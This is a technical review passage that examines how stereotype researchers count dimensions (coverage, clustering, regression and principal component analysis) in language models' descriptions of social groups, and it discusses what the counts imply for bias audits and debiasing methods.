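The closest thing to an independent replication is Ostrow and Lopez's keyword task, which used the same dictionaries and also included GPT-3.5. The four facets matched 45% of the distinct keywords, compared with 54% to 63% in the taxonomy study, though the 45% ignores how often each word came up and includes keywords from people. Both studies suggest that about half of what comes up in free descriptions is outside Warmth and Competence. But Ostrow and Lopez didn't code their keywords into the other dimensions, so their study can't confirm the figures of around 90%.

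Repeating the taxonomy study on a current model would take only 1,366 prompts, and the word lists are public. The topics may well be similar again, since they were similar across a base model, two chatbots and people. The tone and the number of categories that a newer model would decline to describe are harder to predict.

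## What a coverage percentage depends on

Fourteen dimensions covered about 90% of what three language models wrote about social categories. Coverage measures the share of answers that appear on the dimensions' word lists. Researchers can sort the same lists into almost any number of dimensions, so the 90% figure doesn't show that describing the models' stereotypes takes fourteen.

### Merging and splitting the lists

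Merging Sociability and Morality into Warmth doesn't change coverage. Nicolas and colleagues made their Warmth dictionary by combining the Sociability and Morality lists, counting any word on both lists once.

A researcher could keep adding lists, including Competence, Health and Status, until all fourteen formed a single list of more than 15,700 terms, with a label as general as "things people say about groups". That list would match 93.5% of ChatGPT's answers, the same percentage as the fourteen separate lists.

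Splitting a dimension hardly changes the coverage percentage either. Schuster and colleagues got seven dimensions by keeping politics and religion apart, and these would cover almost the same answers as the four facets plus Status and Beliefs.

Coverage can also rise a lot without new dimensions. The original seed words for those six dimensions matched about a fifth of people's answers, while the full dictionaries for the same six matched at least 54% in the 2022 study. The participants and most of the groups differed, so the comparison is rough, but most of the increase must come from added synonyms.

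Nicolas and colleagues also aimed for high coverage, and kept adding words to the dictionaries until coverage was good. Even so, these lists, built from people's answers, also matched most of the models' answers, which suggests that the models describe groups in ordinary vocabulary. But we can't tell from this how many dimensions to divide that vocabulary into.

### Adding up ChatGPT's 93.5%

Dropping a list, unlike merging it, can lower coverage. The figures Nicolas and Caliskan report for ChatGPT 3.5 set limits on coverage for the six dimensions discussed earlier and for each step from Warmth and Competence to all fourteen.

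The fourteen prevalences add up to 118.7%, although the dictionaries matched only 93.5% of the answers, so the average matched answer counts towards about 1.27 dimensions (118.7 ÷ 93.5). "Extroverted", for example, counts towards both sociability and assertiveness. The average is about 1.30 for Mixtral and 1.27 for Llama 3.

Most of the double counting is among the four facets. Their prevalences add up to 70.3%, but together they match only about 54% of the answers, a difference of 16 percentage points. The other ten categories' prevalences add up to 48.4%, and they raise coverage by 39.5 points, so only about 9 points overlap with the facets or with each other.

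The table starts with Warmth and Competence and adds the other categories in order of prevalence. Coverage would be highest if each new category matched only answers that no earlier category matched. It would be lowest if the categories not yet added shared no answers with any others, because omitting them would then leave the most answers uncovered.

| Category added | Prevalence (%) | Lowest possible coverage (%) | Highest possible coverage (%) |
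|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and Competence | – | 54 | 54 |
| Beliefs | 10.2 | 55.3 | 64.2 |
| Status | 9.4 | 64.7 | 73.6 |
| Appearance | 6.6 | 71.3 | 80.2 |
| Emotion | 5.0 | 76.3 | 85.2 |
| Health | 3.6 | 79.9 | 88.8 |
| Occupation | 3.5 | 83.4 | 92.3 |
| Other | 3.4 | 86.8 | 93.5 |
| Deviance | 2.5 | 89.3 | 93.5 |
| Social groups | 2.2 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| Geography | 2.0 | 93.5 | 93.5 |

The number of dimensions depends on the coverage target. Reaching the full 93.5% takes at least seven categories besides Warmth and Competence. Reaching 90% takes six to nine, or eight to eleven dimensions counting Warmth and Competence. Reaching 80% takes three to six, or five to eight dimensions in total. Nobody has argued that 93.5% is the right target, and coverage itself gives no reason to prefer one target to another.

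The same calculation gives a minimum of six further categories for Llama 3's full coverage and five for Mixtral's. Mixtral's minimum is lower partly because the dictionaries match less of what it wrote.

These limits are approximate. Nicolas and Caliskan give the Warmth and Competence figure only as "~54%", and if the true value for ChatGPT were 55.2% or more, six further categories could be enough, rather than seven. The prevalences are also averages across categories, while coverage is a share of responses, so the two could differ slightly if some categories have more terms or longer lists than others.

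Each dimension's unique coverage, the share of answers that only that dimension matches, would be a more useful figure. Geography's could be anywhere from 0% to 2.0%. If it were close to zero, researchers could drop Geography and lose almost no coverage. They would have to keep its words if the figure were close to 2%, but could still move them to another dimension's list.

### Long lists and lucky matches

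A long list matches more words than a short one, and some of those matches are accidental. The Morality dictionary contains "setup", in the sense of framing someone for a crime, so it would also match a remark about a gamer's computer setup.

List length alone doesn't explain the ranking of the dimensions, though. In the 2021 dictionaries, the list for work has 2,051 words, about twice as many as the list for Ability, but only 3.5% of ChatGPT's answers were about occupations, while 20.9% were about ability. The four facets account for about a third of the entries on the 28 lists but match more than half of the answers.

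It is harder to say how impressive 93.5% is, because Nicolas and Caliskan's main analysis doesn't compare it with a chance baseline. One way to get a baseline would be to run the dictionaries on descriptions of something other than people, such as restaurants or cars. Reviewers call restaurants friendly, cheap, attractive and traditional too. If the dictionaries matched 60% of those words, then 93.5% would be 84% of the way from the baseline to perfect coverage:

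(0.935 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.84

We could also match the models' answers against equally long lists of words on random topics. If those lists matched very few of the answers, we could be more confident that the choice of topics matters and not just the number of words.

In their 2024 paper on direction and representativeness, Nicolas and Caliskan used unrelated dictionaries for a different purpose. They tested whether Warmth and Competence scores in ChatGPT's answers correlated with two things in people's answers that they shouldn't be related to: words about the body and fillers such as "uh". None of the correlations was significant, which supports the validity of the Warmth and Competence dictionaries but doesn't show how many answers those dictionaries would match by chance.

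Studies of co-occurrence often include such a baseline. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, counts two attributes, such as low income and basic education, as associated only if they occur together at least twice as often as they would if they were independent. If 20% of the characters in a set of stories had low incomes and 30% had a basic education, 6% would have both by chance, so the threshold would be 12%.

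### What counts as one answer

Some of ChatGPT's answers were phrases, such as "striving for success", and how a program looks these up can change coverage considerably. If it looks up the whole phrase, it will often find nothing, because the dictionaries contain few phrases. If it looks up each word separately, a longer answer has more chances to match. For example, if each word has a 50% chance of being on some list, a one-word answer matches half the time, but an answer with three such words matches 1 − 0.5³, or about 88% of the time.

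Nicolas and Caliskan illustrate their coding only with single words, so it isn't clear which rule applied to phrases. The earlier dictionary study used both kinds of matching, looking up short answers about groups and every word in obituaries. Almost any obituary will contain at least one word from the lists, so coverage would be close to 100% if each obituary counted as one answer.

Coverage also depends on whether repeated answers are counted each time. The seed words matched 20.2% of people's answers but only 6.2% of the distinct answers, because the lists included common words like "friendly" but not rare ones. Coverage of the models' distinct answers is probably also below the headline figures, since most of the unmatched answers appeared only once.

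Some answers count as covered even though they have little content. The 2021 dictionaries include seven entries for not knowing, such as "?" and "I don't know", which the team added by hand after seeing what was left over. The catch-all "Other" is a milder case, since its answers have real content but no common theme. A large enough "Other" would bring any taxonomy to 100% coverage. Without it, ChatGPT's coverage could fall to 90.1% and Mixtral's to 84.1%.

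### Four ways to count to fourteen

Two of the fourteen dimensions the researchers counted also change from one count to the next. The twelve that appear every time are the four facets plus Status, Beliefs, Appearance, Emotion, Health, Deviance, Social groups and Geography.

| Where the list appears | Added to the twelve | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary results, 2022 and 2024 | Occupation, Other | 14 |
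| Example clusters, 2024 | Family, Culture | 14 |
| Prediction of evaluations, 2024 | Occupation, Other, Family | 15 |
| Abstract of the Nicolas and Caliskan paper, 2025 | Occupation, Family | 14 |

Taking Family out of "Other" adds a dimension without changing coverage. Dropping the rest of "Other" then removes a dimension and may lower coverage. The total is fourteen before and after, but the two sets cover different words. The count of fourteen is therefore partly a result of how the researchers handled the smallest topics, though this doesn't cast doubt on the twelve.

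### Why clustering doesn't settle the number

Nicolas and Caliskan clustered ChatGPT's answers with k-means, which puts every answer into some cluster. Coverage is 100% with 2 clusters or with 59, so it can't help researchers choose how many to use.

The tightness of the clusters can't settle how many there should be on its own either. Adding clusters brings the answers closer to the centres of their clusters, until each of the 5,871 distinct answers has its own cluster and the fit is perfect. The statistics used to choose a number balance a tight fit against the number of clusters or the distance between them. They do so in different ways, which helps explain how some could give 2 and others 59. Choosing 59 for variety was sensible for exploring what the answers are about, but it makes the result weak evidence against a smaller number.

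Grouping the 59 clusters into 14 dimensions takes further judgment. For example, the researchers put a cluster containing "inconsiderate", "ungrateful" and "uncooperative" under Sociability. Someone else might have put it under Morality, or made consideration for others its own dimension. A good test would be to ask several people who don't know the taxonomy to sort the 59 clusters and see how many groups they make.

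### Fourteen for the whole list or for each category

Coverage and prevalence are averages over a long list of categories, and covering the whole list can take more dimensions than covering any one category on it. For example, ten categories might each get 60% of their answers from the four facets and another 30% from one special topic, such as health for the blind, beliefs for Catholics or geography for Mexicans. Five dimensions would cover 90% of the answers for any one category, but if all ten special topics were different, covering 90% for the whole list would take fourteen.

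The real figures are less tidy, but the example shows why "fourteen dimensions cover 93.5%" doesn't mean that a model's stereotype of nurses or immigrants has fourteen dimensions. It also doesn't mean that coverage is 93.5% for every category. Coverage could be 98% for teachers and 75% for goths, and anyone auditing how a model treats goths would need the figure for goths. The researchers could report coverage for each category, along with the smallest number of dimensions that reaches 90%.

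Caldera and Mosso (2026), summarising earlier research on social evaluation, write that two broad dimensions can be enough for judging many groups, while judgments of a single group are more detailed. Almost any group can be more or less warm, so Warmth is useful for comparing groups. Geography matters a lot for a few groups and hardly at all for most.

### The researchers' replies

Nicolas and his co-authors accept much of this. They write that no taxonomy will capture the true structure of what people say, and they present theirs as a description that may differ between cultures and periods. Nicolas and Caliskan also accept that researchers can divide or combine the dimensions. On this view, fourteen is a convenient level of detail, and the merging argument is an objection only to treating the coverage figure as proof that models' stereotypes have fourteen dimensions.

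They also argue that some distinctions are worth keeping because the dimensions behave differently. For instance, the facets of Warmth and Competence differ in prevalence, direction and valence. This is a better criterion than coverage, because merging two lists would hide such differences. But it supports some splits more than others. In all three models, Sociability and Morality differed significantly in prevalence but had almost the same average direction. They could still differ in direction for particular categories, such as a group that a model describes as friendly but dishonest.

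Similarity of meaning gives a rather different answer. In 2021, Nicolas and colleagues compared the average embeddings of twelve dictionaries on a scale where 1 means identical. Warmth and Competence were the most similar pair, at 0.90, followed by Warmth and Emotion at 0.87. Health and Social groups were the least similar, at 0.39. Someone who merged the most similar dictionaries first would therefore begin with the two dimensions that psychologists have most wanted to keep apart. Warmth and Competence probably score so high because both dictionaries consist largely of personality adjectives, which appear in similar sentences. So this criterion, too, partly reflects how people use words and not only what they distinguish about groups.

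Variance explained is another possible criterion, and it may favour far fewer dimensions. Nicolas and his co-authors propose usefulness as the criterion. They argue that researchers can test rival taxonomies against each other and should revise this one if another proves more useful.

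## Whether more dimensions predict a model's evaluations better

One way to test a taxonomy's usefulness is to check whether its dimensions help predict how favourably a model rates a group overall. Nicolas and Caliskan did this in their 2024 PNAS Nexus paper on direction and representativeness. They used only Warmth and Competence, but measured the prevalence of each as well as its direction. In their taxonomy preprint of the same year, they tested all the dimensions together. Predictions improved in both studies, but neither compared fourteen dimensions with two.

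### Engineers and musicians

The PNAS Nexus study asked ChatGPT 3.5 for 50 words about each of the 1,366 terms that the taxonomy study also used. SBERT, an embedding model, can't answer questions, so the researchers compared its embedding of each term with its embeddings of 27,075 general words and kept the 50 most similar words, leaving out near-synonyms such as "teens" for "teenagers". They then looked up both sets of words in the Warmth and Competence dictionaries.

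If direction always predicted prevalence, there would be no need to measure both. The researchers therefore tried to predict each term's prevalence from its direction and its direction squared. They included the square because a model might say most about a dimension when a group is at either extreme. The table shows how much of the variance in prevalence was explained by direction.

| Described | Model | Warmth | Competence |
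|---|---|---|---|
| Category terms | ChatGPT | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| Category terms | SBERT | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Surnames | ChatGPT | 36.6% | 26.5% |
| Surnames | SBERT | 4.5% | 12.1% |

For category terms, direction is a very poor predictor of prevalence. ChatGPT's words about the competence of engineers and musicians were almost equally favourable, differing by only 0.07 standard deviations. But the share of its words that were about competence was 1.36 standard deviations higher for engineers. An audit that measured only direction would have found almost no difference between the two groups.

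Some of the paper's other examples are weaker. It describes men and women as similar in Warmth direction, but they differed by one standard deviation on that measure, compared with 1.40 for prevalence. The difference in direction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), perhaps because each category has only about 16 terms. The researchers caution against reading much into significance in these comparisons. Christians and Hindus are a clearer example, differing by 0.08 in Warmth direction and 3.38 in Warmth prevalence.

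Measurement error could also explain part of the low percentages. If only three of a term's words are about competence, one odd word can change its direction score a lot, and noisy scores predict poorly.

The surnames were common among Asian, Hispanic or white Americans. ChatGPT's direction scores explained about a quarter to a third of the variance in prevalence for these names, so the two measures overlap more here. ChatGPT's words about competence were about equally favourable for Hispanic and white surnames (0.93 and 0.88), but they made up 31% of the words for Hispanic surnames and 43% for white ones, a difference that the direction scores don't capture. Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that Hispanic surnames may bring up other content instead, such as foreign origin.

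The study also compared the models with 1,790 Americans, who each described three terms in four words. Across terms, ChatGPT's prevalences correlated with people's at 0.44 for Warmth and 0.50 for Competence. These correlations are much lower than the 0.94 in the taxonomy study, which compared fourteen averages over all categories. ChatGPT and people therefore agree much better on which topics are common overall than on which groups each topic is associated with. Some of the gap is probably noise, since only about eleven people described each term.

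### Better predictions from the same two dimensions

To measure ChatGPT's overall evaluation of a group, the researchers asked it to rate how American society views the group, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). For SBERT, they scored each term's embedding on an axis from negative to positive words. They then used the Warmth and Competence scores to predict these evaluations and people's ratings on the same five-point scale. The table shows the variance explained as they added predictors.

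| Predictors | ChatGPT's own ratings | SBERT's own scores | People's ratings, from ChatGPT's words | People's ratings, from SBERT's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 14.1% | 11.3% | 17.1% | 2.7% |
| Plus prevalence | 20.3% | 16.1% | 22.7% | 13.0% |
| Plus interactions | 31.6% | 33.7% | 32.2% | 16.7% |

An interaction lets the effect of direction depend on prevalence. In the last regression for ChatGPT's own ratings, the effect of Competence direction was

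effect = −0.032 + 0.599 × prevalence

The effect was 0.064 and not statistically significant when about 16% of a term's words were about competence (one standard deviation below the average). It was 0.345 when about 63% were (one standard deviation above). At the higher percentage, moving a group from the lowest possible direction (−1) to the highest (+1) would raise its predicted rating by 0.69 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.13 points at the lower one. People's evaluations of groups followed the same pattern in the 2022 human study.

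One interpretation is that a model gives a dimension more weight when it associates the group strongly with that dimension. But these regressions would also find an interaction if ChatGPT simply rated groups higher when its words for them were more favourable overall. Suppose 10 of 50 words are about competence, eight favourable and two unfavourable. The direction is (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6 and the prevalence is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2. Their product is 0.12, which is also (8 − 2) ÷ 50, the favourable competence words minus the unfavourable ones as a share of the whole list. The regressions didn't include the overall valence of the words, so they can't separate the two explanations.

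The SBERT result is also partly circular because the same embeddings determine a term's 50 words and its valence score. A term close to favourable words will tend to have both favourable words among its 50 and a favourable valence score.

The variance explained in ChatGPT's ratings more than doubled, from 14.1% to 31.6%, without a third dimension. A poor prediction from two rating scales therefore doesn't by itself show that two dimensions are too few. The scales may leave out how much of a model's output is about each dimension.

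### Adding all the dimensions at once

In the taxonomy preprint, Nicolas and Caliskan started with the average valence of a model's words, a predictor the other study lacked. To predict the model's own ratings, they then added the prevalence and direction of every dimension, using valence where they had no direction score. To predict people's ratings, they added only the prevalences.

| Ratings predicted | Source of the words | Valence only | With all dimensions | Gain in points |
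|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | ChatGPT 3.5 | 24.0% | 52.6% | 28.6 |
| Model's own | Mixtral | 27.5% | 42.6% | 15.1 |
| Model's own | Llama 3 | 28.9% | 34.3% | 5.4 |
| People's | ChatGPT 3.5 | 55.3% | 62.0% | 6.7 |
| People's | Mixtral | 29.0% | 40.0% | 11.0 |
| People's | Llama 3 | 27.7% | 32.5% | 4.8 |

The gain for ChatGPT's own ratings is large and hard to explain if only the average positivity of the words matters. For example, "dishonest" and "sickly" might be equally negative, but a model could rate a dishonest group lower than a sickly one.

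The gain for Llama 3 is much smaller. The researchers used word lists from the base model to predict ratings from the chatbot version, which may have partly hidden how well the dimensions predict ratings.

Morality was the only dimension statistically significant in all three models' regressions. Its correlation with ChatGPT's ratings was 0.24, the highest of any dimension, but that alone would account for only about 6% of the variance. Health and Occupation weren't significant for any model. The other twelve categories, including the catch-all "Other", were significant for at least one.

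Part of the gain could also come from measuring valence twice. The valence scores come from automatic word lists and contain errors. Morality direction also roughly measures how good or bad the words are, so adding it could improve the prediction even if ChatGPT's ratings depended only on valence. Asking people to rate the valence of ChatGPT's words would give a more accurate baseline, and any gain over it would be better evidence that content matters.

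### How much chance could add

The larger regressions also have many more predictors. With two scores for each of 15 categories, the researchers added about 30 predictors to a model that had one. In an ordinary regression, the expected gain from k useless predictors is

expected gain = (1 − variance already explained) × k ÷ (n − 2)

where n is the number of independent observations and the original model has one predictor. For ChatGPT's own ratings, valence alone explained 24%. If all 1,366 terms were independent, 30 useless predictors would add only 1.7 percentage points (0.76 × 30 ÷ 1,364). But "wealthy" and "millionaire" stand for the same category and will get similar words and similar ratings. If only the 86 categories counted as independent, the expected gain would be 27 points, nearly as much as the 28.6 that the researchers found. The right figure is somewhere between these extremes.

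To limit this problem, Nicolas and Caliskan used regularised regression, which shrinks each predictor's weight, sometimes to zero, unless the predictor improves the fit enough to justify a larger weight. They chose the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation, fitting the regression on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest. This should remove much of the chance gain, so 27 points is too pessimistic. But cross-validation works less well if "wealthy" is in one part and "millionaire" in the other, because the regression can then predict well just by recognising the category. In the preprint, they don't mention keeping each category's terms together, or say that the reported percentages come from data left out of the fitting.

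Chance is a bigger problem for people's ratings, because the researchers had these only for whole categories. In an ordinary regression on 86 categories, 15 useless predictors would add about 8 points for ChatGPT, which is more than the 6.7 points the 15 prevalences actually added.

The preprint reports a significant improvement for ChatGPT (p = 0.01), but the printed test statistic doesn't support it. A chi-squared value of 6.5 with 15 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.97. For Llama 3, the printed values give a p-value of about 0.06, but the preprint reports less than 0.001. The reported p-values would be right with one degree of freedom, so there may be a misprint, or the p-values may come from a different test. Only Mixtral's improvement is clearly significant as printed. The preprint calls the human analysis exploratory, and that analysis adds little to the case for more dimensions.

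### Fourteen dimensions against two

Even if all the gains are real, they don't show that a model's evaluations depend on fourteen dimensions. The taxonomy study compared valence alone with valence plus everything else, including the four facets of Warmth and Competence. Those facets might account for most of the gain.

The two studies are roughly comparable because both asked ChatGPT 3.5 for words and ratings in the same way. Warmth and Competence, with their prevalences and interactions, explained 31.6% of the variance in its ratings, and valence with all the dimensions explained 52.6%. The 21-point difference probably overstates the advantage of the longer taxonomy, because the 52.6% includes the contribution of overall valence, which the other regression left out, and comes from a different kind of regression with far more predictors.

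The significance tests are somewhat better evidence for the extra dimensions, because each one tests what a dimension adds to a regression that already includes the others and the facets. Beliefs and Emotion were significant for both ChatGPT and Mixtral, and Deviance and Social groups for both Mixtral and Llama 3. With about 30 predictors per model, one or two would be significant by chance, but the same dimensions are less likely to be significant in two models by chance. Some content outside Warmth and Competence therefore probably helps to predict the ratings, though perhaps only four or five dimensions rather than ten.

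The 2025 version doesn't seem to settle this, since its abstract mentions no comparison of the full taxonomy with Warmth and Competence alone. A direct test would start with valence, then add Warmth and Competence, split them into their facets, and finally add the remaining dimensions. At each step, the researchers would predict ratings for whole categories left out of the fitting. If the last step didn't improve those predictions, two dimensions or four facets would be enough to predict the model's evaluations.

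Two studies give more direct evidence that two dimensions are better than one. *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues, 2022) found that words about warmth and competence captured a language model's bias against minority groups better than words about pleasantness did. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (2025), which studied models that process images and text, found that a positive sentence doesn't necessarily describe someone as warm or competent.

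These results also depend on what researchers try to predict. An overall rating from negative to positive favours dimensions with a clear good and bad end, such as Morality. Health did not significantly improve predictions of these ratings, but in the human study it helped to predict which groups people would prioritise for access to healthcare. Nobody has tested whether the health words in a language model's lists predict which patients it would prioritise.

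### Auditing more than the average tone

For an auditor, the difference between direction and prevalence may matter more than the exact number of dimensions. A model's words about competence can be equally favourable for two groups but far fewer for one of them. If a model wrote reference letters for two equally good applicants, it might praise one mainly for skill and the other mainly for being pleasant to work with. A check for negative language would not detect this difference, because neither letter would contain an insult.

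An audit should therefore report prevalence and direction for each group, as well as overall valence. It also helps to score the facets separately. When Li and colleagues scored Morality on its own, they found that some models were strongly negative about particular groups, such as disabled or overweight people, while others were neutral or slightly positive.

Measuring dimensions may also help with chatbots that have learned to sound positive. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* argues that safety training can distort sentiment scores and that Warmth and Competence scores are less affected. Those scores are probably still distorted somewhat, since in the taxonomy study ChatGPT and Mixtral described groups as more able, sociable and moral than people did. Prevalence may be harder to distort, because replacing "unskilled" with "skilled" changes the direction but not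 the number of words about competence.

Auditors also need to test both names and labels. ChatGPT's direction and prevalence scores overlapped much more for surnames than for labels. Nicolas and Caliskan found that biases in one didn't always appear in the other. Labels also produce words that are true by definition, such as "wealthy" for the rich, which are less relevant to bias. Names avoid that problem but may have associations of their own, for example with a famous person.

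Ratings can't replace tests of what a model does, either. Among the six models that Di and colleagues tested on Chinese regions, Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest differences between regions on the Warmth and Competence traits, with an average standard deviation of 0.43. GLM-5.2 had the largest, at 0.66. When the models chose between candidates, Claude tied for the largest differences (0.28) and GLM had the smallest (0.26). That gap is tiny, and both values are close to the 0.30 that a model would get if it ranked all 34 regions in a strict order and always followed it. So the choices don't show that Claude is more biased than GLM, but they do show that a model can rate regions fairly evenly and still treat them unevenly.

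### Removing bias on two dimensions

Several methods for removing bias already use Warmth and Competence. Older methods usually start from word pairs for one kind of group, such as "man" and "woman", and need new pairs for religion or age. *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) instead uses the two dimensions to define which part of an embedding counts as bias. It reports that this reduced bias for several kinds of groups while preserving most of the embeddings' usefulness. Ungless and colleagues reduced stereotypes in a language model with a small amount of further training, without harming its performance on other tasks.

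More recent methods have mostly kept the same two dimensions. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes one that uses a text's Warmth and Competence scores to set how strongly it corrects for bias in that text.

Nicolas and Caliskan point out that such methods aim to correct direction. Suppose a model gives engineers 20 words about competence and musicians 10, and 90% of each group's words are favourable. Both groups have a direction of 0.8, so a method that equalises direction has nothing to correct, even though engineers get twice as many words. A method might still change prevalence as a side effect, but they argue that developers should test for this rather than assume it. The same goes for dimensions that a method leaves out. Making a model describe disabled people as warmer and more competent won't necessarily stop it from describing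 them mainly in terms of their health.

Equal direction is at least an understandable goal, but the right prevalence is less clear. Few people would want a model to talk about engineers and musicians in exactly the same terms, since their jobs differ. The case for equal prevalence is much stronger for surnames, because a surname doesn't indicate a person's skills. There is no good reason for a model to mention competence less often when the name is Hispanic.

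## How many dimensions model representations of traits have

Coverage and prevalence describe the words a model writes. Other researchers have studied the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and have often found that far fewer than fourteen dimensions reproduce much of the variation among traits. In one model, two dimensions reproduced 59% of the variance among 385 traits. This is compatible with the longer taxonomy, because data about many topics can vary in only a few ways.

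### How principal component analysis works

Most of these studies use principal component analysis, which replaces many measurements with a few weighted sums of them. In the invented example below, four groups have scores on six traits, each from a different one of the fourteen dimensions. Zero is the average of the four groups, and negative scores stand for the opposite of a trait, such as "poor" or "sick".

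| Group | Skilled (Ability) | Wealthy (Status) | Healthy (Health) | Friendly (Sociability) | Honest (Morality) | Cheerful (Emotion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Athletes | 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Students | −3 | −4 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Drug addicts | −3 | −2 | −4 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each group is a point in a space with one axis per trait. The first component in the analysis is the line along which the points are most spread out. The second is the line at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. With only two traits on a common scale, the first component's share of the variance is the (1 + r)/2 used in earlier sections.

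Here the scores for skilled, wealthy and healthy rise and fall together, so the first component amounts to their average. It is 3 for doctors and athletes and −3 for students and drug addicts. The second component amounts to the average of friendly, honest and cheerful, which is 2 for doctors and students and −2 for athletes and drug addicts.

To see how much these two numbers reproduce, we can replace every score in the table with the matching average. Doctors then get 3, 3 and 3 for the first three traits instead of 3, 4 and 2. For each group, the squared errors add up to 4 and the squared original scores to 43, so

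variance explained = 1 − (4 ÷ 43) ≈ 0.91

The first component contributes 63% and the second 28%.

The words still come from six dimensions. If they were split evenly among the six, a taxonomy without Health would leave a sixth of the words unmatched, even if health closely followed wealth. The scores can have fewer than six components when they follow fewer separate patterns, but coverage depends on which topics come up.

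The missing 9% can matter a lot for a particular group. Students and drug addicts both score −3 on the first component, but students score lowest on wealth and drug addicts score lowest on health. An auditor who kept only two components would miss this difference.

Researchers have to name the components and decide how many to keep themselves. They name them by looking at the traits with the largest weights, and they keep adding components until the variance explained by each new one drops sharply or the total reaches a threshold such as 70%. Nicolas and Caliskan also had to choose the number of clusters in their analysis, since most of their statistics supported either 2 or 59.

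### 385 traits in one model

The 59% figure comes from *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The traits came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers had rated fictional characters. Each trait is a scale between two opposites, such as "cowardly" and "brave".

To find a trait inside the model, the researchers had another model write ten situations in which the two ends of the scale would lead to different behavior. Qwen then described what it would do in each situation while playing a character from one end. For cunning, for example, it played Petyr Baelish, a schemer in *Game of Thrones*. Each end had five characters, and Qwen answered three times per character in each situation, which produced 150 answers per end. The researchers dropped answers that didn't clearly express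 the trait, averaged the model's internal activations (3,584 numbers) over the rest, and subtracted one end's average from the other's. Fraser and colleagues built their axes from opposite adjectives in much the same way.

The rows in this analysis are therefore traits, not groups as in the invented table. The first component explained 37% of the variance, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%. Scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, vague–precise and diligent–lazy had large weights on the first component, which the researchers interpret as intellectual competence. Warm–cold, friendly–unfriendly and joyful–miserable had large weights on the second, which they interpret as social warmth.

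Both components combine content that the stereotype dictionaries separate. One combines "lazy", an Assertiveness word, with "ignorant", an Ability word. The other combines "miserable", an Emotion word, with "unfriendly", a Sociability word. As in the invented example, several topics vary together along one component of the model's trait representations.

People's impressions have a similar structure. For each of nearly 74,000 pairs of traits, the researchers compared how closely the two go together in the quiz ratings and inside the model. The correlation was 0.76, and 0.71 after they removed pairs of near-synonyms. They also cite a 1968 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, which found a social and an intellectual axis in people's judgments of which traits are similar.

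But two is only one possible count from these data. Two components leave 41% of the variance unexplained, and reaching 90% takes 21. The researchers also report the participation ratio, which estimates the effective number of components without a cutoff:

participation ratio = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared variance shares)

If five components each carried 20%, the ratio would be 5. It is about 2.1 for the invented table and 5.16 for Qwen's traits. The smaller components also hold much of the structure that the model shares with people. When the researchers removed the first component, the correlation with people's trait relations was still 0.61, down from 0.76.

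### Traits and roles in larger models

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on three larger models in *The Assistant Axis*. With Claude's help, they listed 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". For each trait, they gave the models five pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. They also had the models play 275 roles, such as engineer, teenager and ghost. They represented each role by a model's average activations while playing it, minus the average across all roles.

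| Model | Components for 70% of trait variance | First trait component | Second trait component | Components for 70% of role variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | Regulated to reactive | Understated to expansive | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | Regulated to reactive | Analytical to intuitive | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | Agreeable to antagonistic | Analytical to intuitive | 19 |

Fairly few components are again enough to describe the traits, but they don't clearly correspond to Warmth and Competence. Llama's first component is close to Warmth. But in Qwen and Llama, the third component runs from approachable traits such as "empathetic" to intellectual ones such as "erudite", which puts warmth and a kind of competence at opposite ends. Lu and colleagues think the first component measures how closely a trait matches the models' usual helpful-assistant manner. If so, it partly reflects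 how companies train chatbots, not only how people describe each other.

The results for roles are more relevant to stereotypes, because many of the roles are occupations. The number of dimensions ranges from 4 to 19 across the three models, even though they all had the same list of roles, so a low number in one model is weak evidence about another. The fantastical roles also affect the result. The first role component has bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other, a contrast that would hardly matter in a list of ordinary social categories. A model may also draw on different associations when it plays a teacher than when it describes teachers.

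In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) got higher numbers by estimating intrinsic dimension instead of counting components. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which a persona can differ from its close neighbours. The surface of a globe, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 2 because latitude and longitude are enough to locate a city, although the surface curves through three-dimensional space. The researchers collected activations from three small models while the models played about 2,000 personas. Three quarters of the personas came from a collection covering professions, demographics and values, and the rest were literary characters.

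For the personas, the estimates ranged from 15 to 17 in Mistral, 17 to 20 in Qwen and 20 to 23 in Llama. These are higher than the component counts for traits, probably because the method includes small differences between similar personas, which a 70% threshold can discard. The closeness of some estimates to 14 doesn't confirm the stereotype taxonomy, because Xu and colleagues estimated how many directions there are, not whether any of them correspond to Health or Status.

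### Evaluation, potency and activity

Long before language models, psychologists found that a few dimensions summarise many ratings. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and others asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. Three dimensions accounted for most of the differences in the ratings: Evaluation (good or bad), Potency (strong or weak) and Activity (active or passive).

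Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in the embeddings that models assign to words before any further processing. They built 28 axes, each from ten pairs of opposites, and measured where 301 words fell on each axis. Three components preserved 40% to 55% of the variance, compared with about 11% if the axes had been unrelated.

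In the Gemma models the researchers examined most closely, the first component was clearly Evaluation and the third was roughly Activity. The second was what they call "vibrancy" rather than Potency, and it ran from words like "plain" and "slow" to words like "spicy" and "fiery".

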